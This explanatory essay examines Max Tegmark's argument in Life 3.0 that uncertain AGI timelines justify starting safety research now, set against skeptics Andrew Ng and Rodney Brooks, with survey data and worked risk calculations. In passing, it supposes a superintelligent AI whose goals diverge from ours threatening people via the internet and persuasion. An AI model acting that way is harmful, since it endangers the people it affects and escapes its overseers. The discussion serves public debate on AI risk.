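# Tegmark's reply in Life 3.0 to the view that human-level AI is too far off to worry about

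## The techno-skeptics and their case for not worrying yet

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a book for general readers about the future of life with artificial intelligence (AI). Three years earlier, Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose first big aim was to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. In chapter 1 he replies to a group of well-known AI researchers he calls techno-skeptics, who held that human-level AI was too far off to worry about yet. His reply fills only a few paragraphs, but it addresses both how far off such AI is and whether that distance is a reason to wait. A person can agree with the skeptics on one of these questions and disagree on the other.

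Any forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends heavily on how the term is defined. Tegmark defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to match or beat people at any cognitive task. He also calls AGI "strong AI" or "human-level AI," and uses "superintelligence" for general intelligence far beyond the human level. AGI is a demanding standard because it covers any cognitive task. A program that outplays every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else has only narrow intelligence, and one that beats people at mathematics and law but can't plan a dinner still falls short of AGI.

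### Two questions and three schools

Tegmark thinks the controversy over AGI is about when, if ever, it will arrive and what its arrival will mean for humanity. He identifies three schools of thought that he takes seriously because each includes world-leading experts.

Digital utopians mostly expect AGI within twenty to a hundred years and think it will almost certainly be good. Tegmark's main example is Larry Page of Google, whom he watched argue about this with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

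Tegmark belongs to what he calls the beneficial-AI movement. Its members also think AGI may well come this century, but they believe people have to work for a good outcome. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued to Tegmark in Paris in 2014 that some questions need answers before AGI arrives, and that they are so hard that researchers should start on them now.

The techno-skeptics, one of Tegmark's three schools, think AGI is too remote to worry about yet. Tegmark adds a fourth group, the Luddites, to his chart of the debate. They are convinced that the outcome will be bad and oppose AI altogether. He is keen to distinguish his own camp from them because, before 2015, mainstream researchers often dismissed talk of AI risk as Luddite scaremongering.

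Tegmark finds it interesting that the skeptics and the utopians on the chart both advise not worrying but agree on little else. The skeptics think nothing will happen for a very long time, while the utopians expect something wonderful fairly soon, a belief that skeptics like to mock as "the rapture of the geeks." An argument that refutes one group may therefore not affect the other. Proof that AGI was ten years away, for example, would undermine the skeptics' case but encourage the utopians. And since the skeptics' position is about timing, it doesn't commit them to any view on whether AGI would be safe once it came.

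Tegmark states the techno-skeptics' position in two slightly different ways. In his main text, they believe that *superhuman* AGI won't happen for hundreds of years; in the caption to his chart, they believe that *human-level* AGI won't happen in the foreseeable future. The difference matters a little, because machines could reach human level long before they went far past it, and "the foreseeable future" may be much shorter than centuries. In both versions, the skeptics make a forecast and infer from it that worrying now is silly.

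### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Tegmark chooses Andrew Ng to represent the skeptics. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Tegmark quotes him as saying, "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The book's notes give no source for the quotation, and the origin of that exact wording is uncertain, but Ng made the comparison repeatedly in different words.

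The fullest version of Ng's comparison with Mars comes from *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the website Fusion that is now on Splinter. The robotics site Robohub listed it under the same title on 27 February 2015. Ng said he did not personally work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He hoped that people would have colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, and said that overpopulation might then be a serious problem, with people dying of pollution. To anyone who asked how he could not care about those deaths, his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

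Ng's references to robots came later. The blurb for a talk he gave the following month, reproduced in insideHPC's *Livestream GTC Keynote on Deep Learning at Baidu at 11:00am PT* (2015), mentions "evil killer robots" as an example of the hype around the field. In a 2016 Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng compared worrying about "AI evil superintelligence" today to worrying about crowding on Mars, and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The version closest to Tegmark's comes from a San Francisco conference in March 2016, where Ng said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later, in a Stanford talk reported by Lynch (2017), he said only that the first worry was "a little bit like" the second.

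Ng's remark about how he chose to spend his own time had thus become a judgment on whether anyone should worry. Ng kept the word "today" in all his later versions, but Tegmark leaves it out. The omission matters because Ng wasn't denying that the problem could become real. At the San Francisco conference, he granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about. Tegmark warns that readers who know only the Mars line might wrongly conclude that Ng doesn't care about AI safety. He says he knows that Ng does, and that Ng puts short-term problems first because he expects AGI later.

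The joke implies that AGI is very far away, that nobody can usefully work on its dangers yet, and that worrying about them does harm.

Ng argued that human-level AI was far off because of how machines learned at the time. When the Fusion interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years, he gave no date but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now." His example was machine translation. English-Chinese systems had trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some very different way. On Quora he made a related point about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Nearly all of its economic value still came from supervised learning,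 in which a system learns from labelled examples, so the supply of labelled data limited what it could do.

This was decent evidence in 2015 that something was missing, but much weaker evidence about how long the missing piece would take to find. Ng more or less conceded this when he wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and that none of them could predict when one would come. He also said "I don't know" while giving his figure of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. That figure was for AI that turns evil, in the Fusion interview, or AI that becomes sentient, in Lynch's account, rather than for AGI. Tegmark's definition of AGI requires neither malice nor feeling, and he fears very competent machines whose goals differ from ours.

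A distant danger can still be worth preparing for if there is something useful to do about it, but Ng could see nothing to do. He said the danger was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that." The Mars comparison fits this claim best. A planner who set out in 2015 to relieve crowding on Mars would have had no settlement to study and no idea what the colonists would build, so most of the plans would have been useless by the time anyone needed them. The claim is also fairly modest, since Ng was speaking for himself. He told the San Francisco audience that he had no objection to other people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it." The strength of his claim depends on whether today's AI systems are enough like later ones to learn from. Mars had no people to study, but many AI systems already existed in 2015, including some that Ng was building.

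The harm Ng mainly had in mind was job loss. He thought that smarter machines could displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm labourers. In March 2016 he expected this to begin within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or, as something Americans might accept more readily, paying people to study. He saw talk of killer robots as a diversion from this problem. He wrote on Quora that it was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom," and by 2017 he was complaining that it served to whitewash the problem of lost jobs. He also told Tegmark, at a conference in Boston, that worrying about AI risk could slow the progress of AI.

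These two harms are somewhat at odds, since someone who feared for people's jobs might welcome slower progress. Ng also did not name, in any of these interviews, a policy or budget that the fear of superintelligence had distorted. The charge is plausible where attention is scarce, but it needs an example, because governments can in principle fund retraining and a little safety research in the same year.

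### Rodney Brooks and the hundred percent

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, told Tegmark at a birthday party in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AGI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark later wrote to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen." His claim is unusual for its certainty. Tegmark was 47 at the time, so it covers perhaps four or five decades, far less than the centuries other skeptics mention.

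Brooks had sounded less certain in print only a month before. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on Robohub, he still called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years," and thought that with spectacular luck the next thirty years might bring a machine with "the intentionality of a lizard." But he also described the time scale of AI as "a completely open question." He cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that people were just guessing. That view is hard to reconcile with his 100% certainty about the next half-century.

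Brooks gave his reasons at greatest length in an essay published in September 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out (Brooks, 2017). He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he suspects that people may not be clever enough to build it, and he is sure that it is much further off than most pundits suppose. Most of the essay explains why he thinks they get this wrong.

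One mistake is to confuse performance with competence. When a stranger gives us good directions, we assume they can also tell us how to pay on the bus, and with people such guesses usually work. Brooks gives the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, and that nobody can eat one. The labelling systems of 2017 had none of this knowledge and could not answer questions at all. Brooks had made the same argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), where he observed that chess programs could beat any human but couldn't explain why a move was good, and that an image labeller might mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby.

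This was an accurate description of AI at the time, and Tegmark doesn't dispute it. He makes a similar point himself, remarking that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. The argument shows that a run of impressive demonstrations in 2017 was no sign that AGI was close, but it doesn't establish how long systems would stay so narrow.

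Brooks criticizes what he calls "exponentialism" in people who predict dates by extending a curve, usually Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, working from four data points, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and the pattern lasted for half a century with a somewhat longer doubling time. Brooks explains that this was possible because a digital circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons without changing the result, until quantum effects interfered. Few other trends have a mechanism like that, and even a real exponential can stop when people no longer want more of what is growing.

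He had made this mistake himself. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. He used to show these figures to research sponsors and ask what everyone would do with so much memory. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once a pocket device could hold a person's whole music library, buyers stopped asking for more.

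Brooks thinks AI progress was never exponential. Deep learning took thirty years to develop, nobody predicted its success, and no law determines how often such breakthroughs happen. This is a strong objection to forecasters who predict the year of AGI by extrapolating a graph, but it does little to support his 100 percent certainty. Breakthroughs that follow no schedule can come early as well as late, and Brooks accepts that some neglected area of AI research may suddenly produce another jump.

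Brooks's remaining complaint is that people treat AGI as if it were magic. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play church music and display pages of his own *Principia*, but he wouldn't know how it worked and so couldn't tell what its limits were. He might suppose that it could run forever without recharging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who warn him about AGI are in Newton's position. When they tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, he answers, "That is not an argument." His objection is that nobody yet knows how to build AGI or what its properties would be, so people easily come to assume that its powers would be unlimited.

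This is a fair objection to anyone who defends a prediction by appealing to powers they can't specify. But if nobody can say what AGI would be like, nobody can say that it would be manageable either, and Brooks comes close to saying that it would be. He expects a long series of less capable machines to come first, so that AGI won't arrive suddenly and people will have time to adjust. He also expects any new system to spread slowly, because the physical world is slow to change. In 2017, for example, he was still finding factory computers that ran Windows 3.0, a version from 1990.

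## Tegmark's reply: nobody knows the date, and safety research takes time

Tegmark disputes both the skeptics' confidence in their forecast and the conclusion they draw from it, but he doesn't lay his reply out step by step. Most of it appears in chapter 1, in a list of popular myths about AI, and the part about physics and computing power comes in chapters 2 and 3. Put in order, it goes like this:

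1. No law of physics forbids AGI, and a shortage of computing power is no longer a strong reason to rule it out.
2. Leading experts disagree about when AGI will come, so nobody can put the chance of its coming this century at zero.
3. Some of the problems of making AGI safe may take decades to solve.
4. A modest investment in safety research makes sense if the risk is non-negligible, even if it isn't high.

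Therefore, safety research should start now.

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a Future of Life Institute web page, has nearly the same wording for everything except the point about computing power.

Tegmark's argument doesn't imply that AGI is close. He calls it a myth that we know whether superhuman AGI will come this century. He asks what happened to the fusion power plants and flying cars that people once promised, and recalls that some of the founders of AI expected ten men to make a significant advance during a two-month study in the summer of 1956. In chapter 3 he writes that there is "absolutely no guarantee" that anyone will build human-level AGI in our lifetime, or ever. He agrees with skeptics that AI enthusiasts have a bad record, so pointing this out doesn't answer his argument.

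The argument has a gap, though. Expert disagreement is supposed to show that the chance of AGI this century isn't zero, but the investment makes sense only if the risk is non-negligible. A one-in-a-trillion chance isn't zero either, and nobody would buy insurance against it. Tegmark uses both standards. He writes that starting now is smart as long as we're not 100% sure that AGI won't come this century, and a few lines later he asks for a non-negligible risk. The second standard is better, and expert disagreement is probably enough to meet it. If a good number of experts expect AGI within decades, an outsider who can't tell which experts are right should give that view some real weight.

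### Physics and computing power

Tegmark's case that AGI is physically possible depends on what he calls substrate independence, the idea that the same computation can run on many different materials. His example is the NAND gate, a device that takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build one from transistors, or from switches and an electromagnet, and by connecting enough of them they can compute any well-defined function. He describes a brain as a collection of quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, so in his view intelligence doesn't require flesh or blood. He also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the physical limit on computing is 10³³ times beyond the technology of the day. Even if computers doubled in power every couple of years, they would take more than two centuries to reach that limit.

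This is a good answer to people who think AGI is impossible, provided they accept that thinking is a kind of computation. But Brooks and Ng don't say AGI is impossible. Computing power is more relevant to their position, since a person could accept that AGI is possible and still believe it will be centuries before an affordable computer can run it.

Tegmark measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Multiplying two 19-digit numbers is one such operation. He points out that the brain's computing power depends greatly on the question being asked. A person doing those multiplications with pencil and paper manages less than 0.01 FLOPS, but typical published estimates put the power needed to simulate a brain at about 10¹⁷ FLOPS. That was roughly the power of the Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, which cost about $300 million. The 10¹⁷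 figure could be much too low if an accurate simulation has to include individual molecules.

AGI needs only as much computing as human-level intelligence requires, which may be far less than simulating the brain would take. Nobody knows how much that is, but Tegmark cites an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion FLOPS to match the image processing of a human retina, and that the whole brain does about ten thousand times as much computation as a retina. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ FLOPS, about what a well-chosen $1,000 computer could do in 2015. The estimate for simulating the brain is ten thousand times higher, but machines that could reach even that already existed when Tegmark was writing.

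Later work supports this range. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

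Carlsmith also explains why having enough hardware doesn't mean that AGI is near. Somebody has to create the software, and in machine learning that means training a system, which takes far more computation than running it. Training one image classifier took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it used to label a picture. Tegmark's figures cover only running a system as capable as a brain, so he may have been too quick to dismiss hardware as an obstacle. He concedes that nobody knows how far away the right software is, so his hardware argument removes one reason for thinking AGI must be centuries off without showing when it will arrive.

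### Decades of research and home insurance

Tegmark's main support for the claim that safety problems may take decades to solve is in chapter 7, where he argues that people would have to get a superintelligent machine to learn their goals, adopt them, and keep them as it becomes more intelligent. He finds the last the hardest. If programmers told a machine to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, and it then discovered that there are no souls, it's unclear what it would do next. Other goals might turn out to be just as confused. In 2017 he regarded all three problems as unsolved.

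In a podcast interview reproduced in *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), Tegmark said that we might not need some of the answers from safety research for 30 years, but that it might take 30 years to get them. He added that a research community takes time to build, so nobody could wait 20 years and then expect to have one immediately.

The figure of 30 years is a guess, and Tegmark says only that safety research *may* take that long. A skeptic could fairly ask why anyone should trust a forecast for the research when nobody can forecast AGI. But if the research could take either five years or fifty, people who put it off are betting that it will take close to five.

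Tegmark argues that the risk needn't be high to justify safety research, which he compares to home insurance. Homeowners who don't expect a fire still buy insurance, because a fire is possible and would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, a person can support some safety research while thinking that AGI probably won't arrive this century, or that it will probably turn out well.

The comparison with home insurance is imperfect. Insurers know how often houses burn down, but nobody has comparable records for AGI. Insurance also pays out after a fire, whereas safety research is meant to prevent the disaster and might not work. The most important difference here is timing. Home insurance takes effect almost at once, so a homeowner who knew that no fire could start for 20 years would sensibly wait 19 years to buy it. Safety research is more like a policy with a 30-year waiting period. The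 insurance analogy explains why it is worth spending some money on a small risk, but the long lead time is the reason to spend it now.

### A worked example

In the following illustration, the 2055 date comes from a poll that Tegmark cites, and the 30-year figure comes from his interviews. The other numbers are invented.

Suppose that AGI is 10% likely by 2037, 50% likely by 2055 and 80% likely by 2100, with the chance rising in a straight line between those dates. Suppose also that safety research takes 30 years and is useless until it is complete. If the research starts in 2017, it finishes in 2047, 10 years into the 18-year stretch from 2037 to 2055, so the chance that AGI comes first is 10% plus 10/18 of 40%, or about 32%. If the research starts in 2037, it finishes in 2067, 12 years into the 45-year stretch from 2055 to 2100, so that chance is 50% plus 12/45 of 30%, or 58%.

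A skeptic might think AGI is only 1% likely by 2100, with the chance spread evenly over the 83 years from 2017. The same calculation then gives 0.36% for the early start and 0.60% for the late one.

| Forecast | Chance AGI comes first if research starts in 2017 | Chance AGI comes first if research starts in 2037 | Added risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2055 | 32% | 58% | 26 points |
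| 1% by 2100 | 0.36% | 0.60% | 0.24 points |

The added risk from waiting is the chance that AGI arrives between 2047 and 2067, after the early research would have finished but before the late research does. Waiting adds no risk only if that chance is zero. Brooks's 100% certainty would make it zero if it extended to 2067, when Tegmark would be about 100 years old. The reply works against Brooks because waiting adds risk once he gives up that certainty. A person who was sure that AGI would arrive by 2040 would also gain nothing from a 30-year project begun in 2017, unless unfinished research was useful.

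The reply is much weaker against the skeptic at 1%, for whom waiting adds only about a hundredth as much risk as on the first forecast. Suppose AGI is certain to be a disaster without the research and certain to be safe with it. On the first forecast, starting early is worthwhile if the harm from the disaster would be more than about four times the cost of the early start. For the skeptic, the threshold is about 400 times. Any doubt about whether AGI would go badly, or whether the research would work, raises both figures. The skeptic therefore has reason to support an early start only if they believe that the stakes are high and the research is cheap.

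The example also assumes that a year of research in 2017 achieves as much as a year in 2037. If researchers starting in 2037 could do all the work in 15 years, they would finish in 2052, and on the first forecast waiting would add 11 points of risk instead of 26. If they could do it in 10, they would finish in 2047 anyway, and there would be no reason to start early.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some work is worth more done early and some done late. One reason to wait is that it is hard to see from a distance exactly what a problem will look like. But choosing a direction and building up a field are worth more early on, and steps that must happen in sequence can't all be left to the last minute. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also agrees with Tegmark that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that planning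 needn't wait for certainty.

### Could a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

Tegmark never says how large a risk has to be before it counts as non-negligible, which invites the objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can seem to justify enormous sacrifices. A stranger could threaten to destroy the galaxy unless you hand over your wallet, and you couldn't be 100% sure the threat was empty. Tegmark is more exposed to this problem than most people because he thinks life could flourish throughout the cosmos for billions of years. If the loss of that future counts in full, almost any probability of it will look large enough to act on.

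In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley discuss a similar difficulty for longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. One prominent longtermist argument for preventing catastrophes also implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices to prevent them, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. But Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need that argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention.

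An economist's calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI in most of the scenarios modelled, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For comparison, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

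Applying the same value of a life to the skeptic at 1% gives another illustration. Suppose that AGI without the research has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that the research has a one-in-ten chance of preventing this. The skeptic's 0.24% then falls to 0.0024%, which is worth about $240 per person, or nearly $80 billion for the whole United States. Twenty extra years of research at $10 million a year would cost $200 million. This estimate ignores everyone outside the country and the fact that the deaths would be decades away, but the benefit is about 400 times the cost. For the cost to exceed the benefit, the skeptic would have to give the research less than about one chance in 4,000 of working. A skeptic who agrees with Ng that there is nothing useful to do yet might give it odds that low, but that is an objection to the research rather than to acting on small probabilities.

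Tegmark therefore has good reason to ask for only a modest investment, which can be worthwhile at probabilities a skeptic might accept, even without counting billions of years of future life. The request was also easy to make in 2017, because so little money was going into the field. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research in 2015, which, with some extra money from Open Philanthropy, funded 37 of the about 300 teams that applied. In *A physicist on why AI safety is ‘the most important conversation’*, a Verge interview published when the book came out, Tegmark complained that billions of dollars were going into making AI more powerful and almost nothing into making it safe.

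In chapter 7, Tegmark asks for more, saying it would be safest to start "devoting our best efforts" to aligning AI's goals with ours. The comparison with home insurance can't justify that. People who think AGI is 50% likely by 2055 may well agree with him. A skeptic who puts the chance at 1% has a reason to fund some safety research but can still put nearer problems first, which is roughly the position Tegmark attributes to Ng.

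## How confident can anyone be that AGI is far away?

Tegmark's reply depends on experts disagreeing about when AGI will come. His main evidence is a poll of AI researchers at a conference his own institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. They gave the year by which they thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely. The median answer was 2055 according to *Life 3.0* and 2045 according to the Future of Life Institute. The ten-year difference matters little to his argument because some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

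The people polled weren't typical of their field. They had come to a meeting about the long-term future of AI, run by a group that wanted more safety research, and anyone who thought AGI was centuries off had less reason to attend. The median estimate was therefore probably earlier than it would have been among AI researchers in general. This bias should also have narrowed the range of answers, yet even these researchers disagreed by centuries.

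### What larger surveys found

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed a more skeptical group in 2016. His survey was sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title given to distinguished researchers, and 80 replied. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

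In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked the fellows about risk, and that Bostrom's case for concern never depended on superintelligence being imminent. Etzioni's categories were also too broad to show most of the disagreement. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2400, so a fellow who agreed exactly with the Puerto Rico median would have counted among the 92.5%. Still, a quarter of the distinguished group surveyed thought superintelligence would never come, a more skeptical view than Ng's or Brooks's.

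Katja Grace and colleagues ran much larger surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and about a fifth replied (352 people). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is based on their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events.

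| Survey | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Human-level AI | 2055 or 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, as above | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, as above | 2116 |
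| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beating 90th-percentile professionals | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

The 2026 panel gave its dates assuming that the milestone arrives this century. People who doubt that it will would give a later date, or none. The panel also answered before that autumn's AI releases and mathematical proofs, so its estimates may already be outdated.

On these figures, experts commonly thought in 2016 that AGI was probably decades away, and they still do. It was never typical for them to be certain that it was centuries away.

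### Does disagreement mean that nobody knows?

A skeptic can accept all these numbers and still reject Tegmark's conclusion. When experts disagree, some of them must be wrong, but they need not all be guessing. Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century, and Alfred Wegener was right from the start. Brooks may be right in the same way.

Grace and colleagues found evidence against this in their 2016 and 2023 surveys of researchers. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers asked about occupations gave dates 77 years later than those asked about tasks in 2016, and 69 years later in 2023. The questions were assigned at random, so one group can't have known much more than the other. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording of the question strongly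 influenced their answers.

The forecasts are also unstable. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to do every task 13 years earlier than respondents to a similar survey had a year before. In 2016, researchers in Asia expected the same milestone in 30 years and those in North America in 74, although they read the same papers. Respondents to the 2016 survey also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but chatbots could do it by the end of 2022.

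Opinion can change even faster than this. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Tegmark's conclusion that "we simply don't know" therefore looks right for the surveyed experts as a group. A single forecaster might still know, but anyone who claims to needs evidence beyond confidence, such as a good record or an argument that the others have missed. The optimists don't know either, since a median of 2047 is no more reliable than the answers that produced it.

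### Moonshine and bilge

Tegmark also points to the "dismal track record" of techno-skeptic predictions. He notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. His other example is Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

Rutherford was speaking at a scientific meeting in Leicester about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. According to *The Times*, he said that a single collision might release more energy than the proton had supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine." He was right about the method, since most of the protons missed. Szilard thought of using neutrons in a self-sustaining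 reaction, but he didn't yet know of an element that would work. John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford took the prospect more seriously in private, and had warned a senior British official that it might one day matter for defence.

Woolley's objection was mostly about money. He told *Time* magazine that he didn't think anybody would ever pay for such a thing, and that spending the same amount on telescopes would teach us more about the universe. The Apollo programme soon proved him badly wrong about what governments would pay for. But no person has yet travelled to another planet, so his forecast about human interplanetary travel has been correct for 70 years.

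Both remarks are weaker examples than they look, much as Ng's line about Mars became more sweeping without the word "today." Rutherford's is still useful to Tegmark because Rutherford, a leading expert, correctly saw that the known method wouldn't work and dismissed the goal for that reason, shortly before someone else thought of another method. Ng's 2015 argument that human-level AI would need very different algorithms has the same weakness.

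Two famous mistakes are too few to show how often pessimistic predictions fail, though, and it is just as easy to find predictions that were too optimistic. Tegmark himself mentions fusion power, flying cars and the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The Dartmouth proposal was fairly modest, promising only a significant advance on one or more problems. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, went further in 1965, predicting that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

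Flying cars have also fallen short of a recent forecast. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) recalls a forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. They earned nothing, and one of the leading companies went bankrupt twice.

If anything, the history of AI itself contains more failed promises than failed dismissals. Experts seem to be overconfident about distant technology in both directions. That is enough for Tegmark, who needs to show only that it is unsafe to forecast a probability of zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 5% and 50%.

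### Scoring Brooks

Unlike most people in this debate, Brooks publishes dated predictions and scores them every year. For Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, he gave 2200 as his date for AGI. In his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he wished he had said 2300, the date he was by then using in his talks. The average among Ford's 18 respondents was 2099, and Brooks wondered whether he had skewed it. His answer raised the average slightly, from about 2093.

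Ford had asked for the year by which AGI was at least 50% likely, so Brooks's answer is hard to reconcile with his 100% certainty that AGI won't come in Tegmark's lifetime. If the 50% is spread evenly over the years from 2018 to 2200, AGI has about a 13% chance of arriving before 2067, when Tegmark would be 100. If the end year is 2300, the chance is about 9%. Brooks may well think AGI is much less likely in the early decades than in the later ones, but he can't consistently put the chance at zero while also holding that breakthroughs follow no schedule.

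In his 2019 essay, Brooks argues that AGI is far off. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before cars can drive themselves anywhere a person can drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, said such cars would take 30 to 50 years. If he is right, AGI will take at least that long, and Brooks thinks it will take much longer, since driving is only a small part of what people can do.

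The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the accuracy of Urmson's forecast. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that Urmson had also predicted small deployments within five years, then a gradual rollout over 30 to 50 years. A technology can exist for decades before everyone uses it. Brooks replied that the early deployments would be limited services, and that full autonomy was still 30 to 50 years away.

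More fundamentally, anyone who expects AGI by 2040 already disagrees with Urmson's forecast, because AGI would bring self-driving cars with it. Brooks can't use the forecast against them unless he first shows that it allows for an early breakthrough in AI. Brooks's argument also matters less for safety than for the definition of AGI. Tegmark stresses that a dangerous system would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, and a machine that outthinks people at science and persuasion could be a serious threat even if it drove badly.

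Brooks did well on self-driving cars. When Elon Musk promised a million self-driving Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, Brooks correctly predicted there would be none. In his January 2026 scorecard, he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well, and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Robots still couldn't carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door, or help an old person out of bed. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, fit that description, though he admits he didn't foresee them.

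Some of Brooks's success comes from the form of his predictions. In many of them, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he is wrong only if it happens sooner. The prediction counts as correct even if the event happens 40 years later or never. These predictions were useful corrections to the hype of 2018, but they mostly test whether he can spot exaggeration.

Brooks has also become more lenient in marking his own predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, he points out that Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote staff who can instruct a confused car, and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. He is right that this isn't what the industry promised.

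But he now agrees to count cars with remote help for his prediction about taxi services in 50 cities. He also predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between points they choose in a major American city before 2032. If he counted cars with remote help there too, he would probably have to mark that prediction wrong, because Waymo already runs a service much like Uber's.

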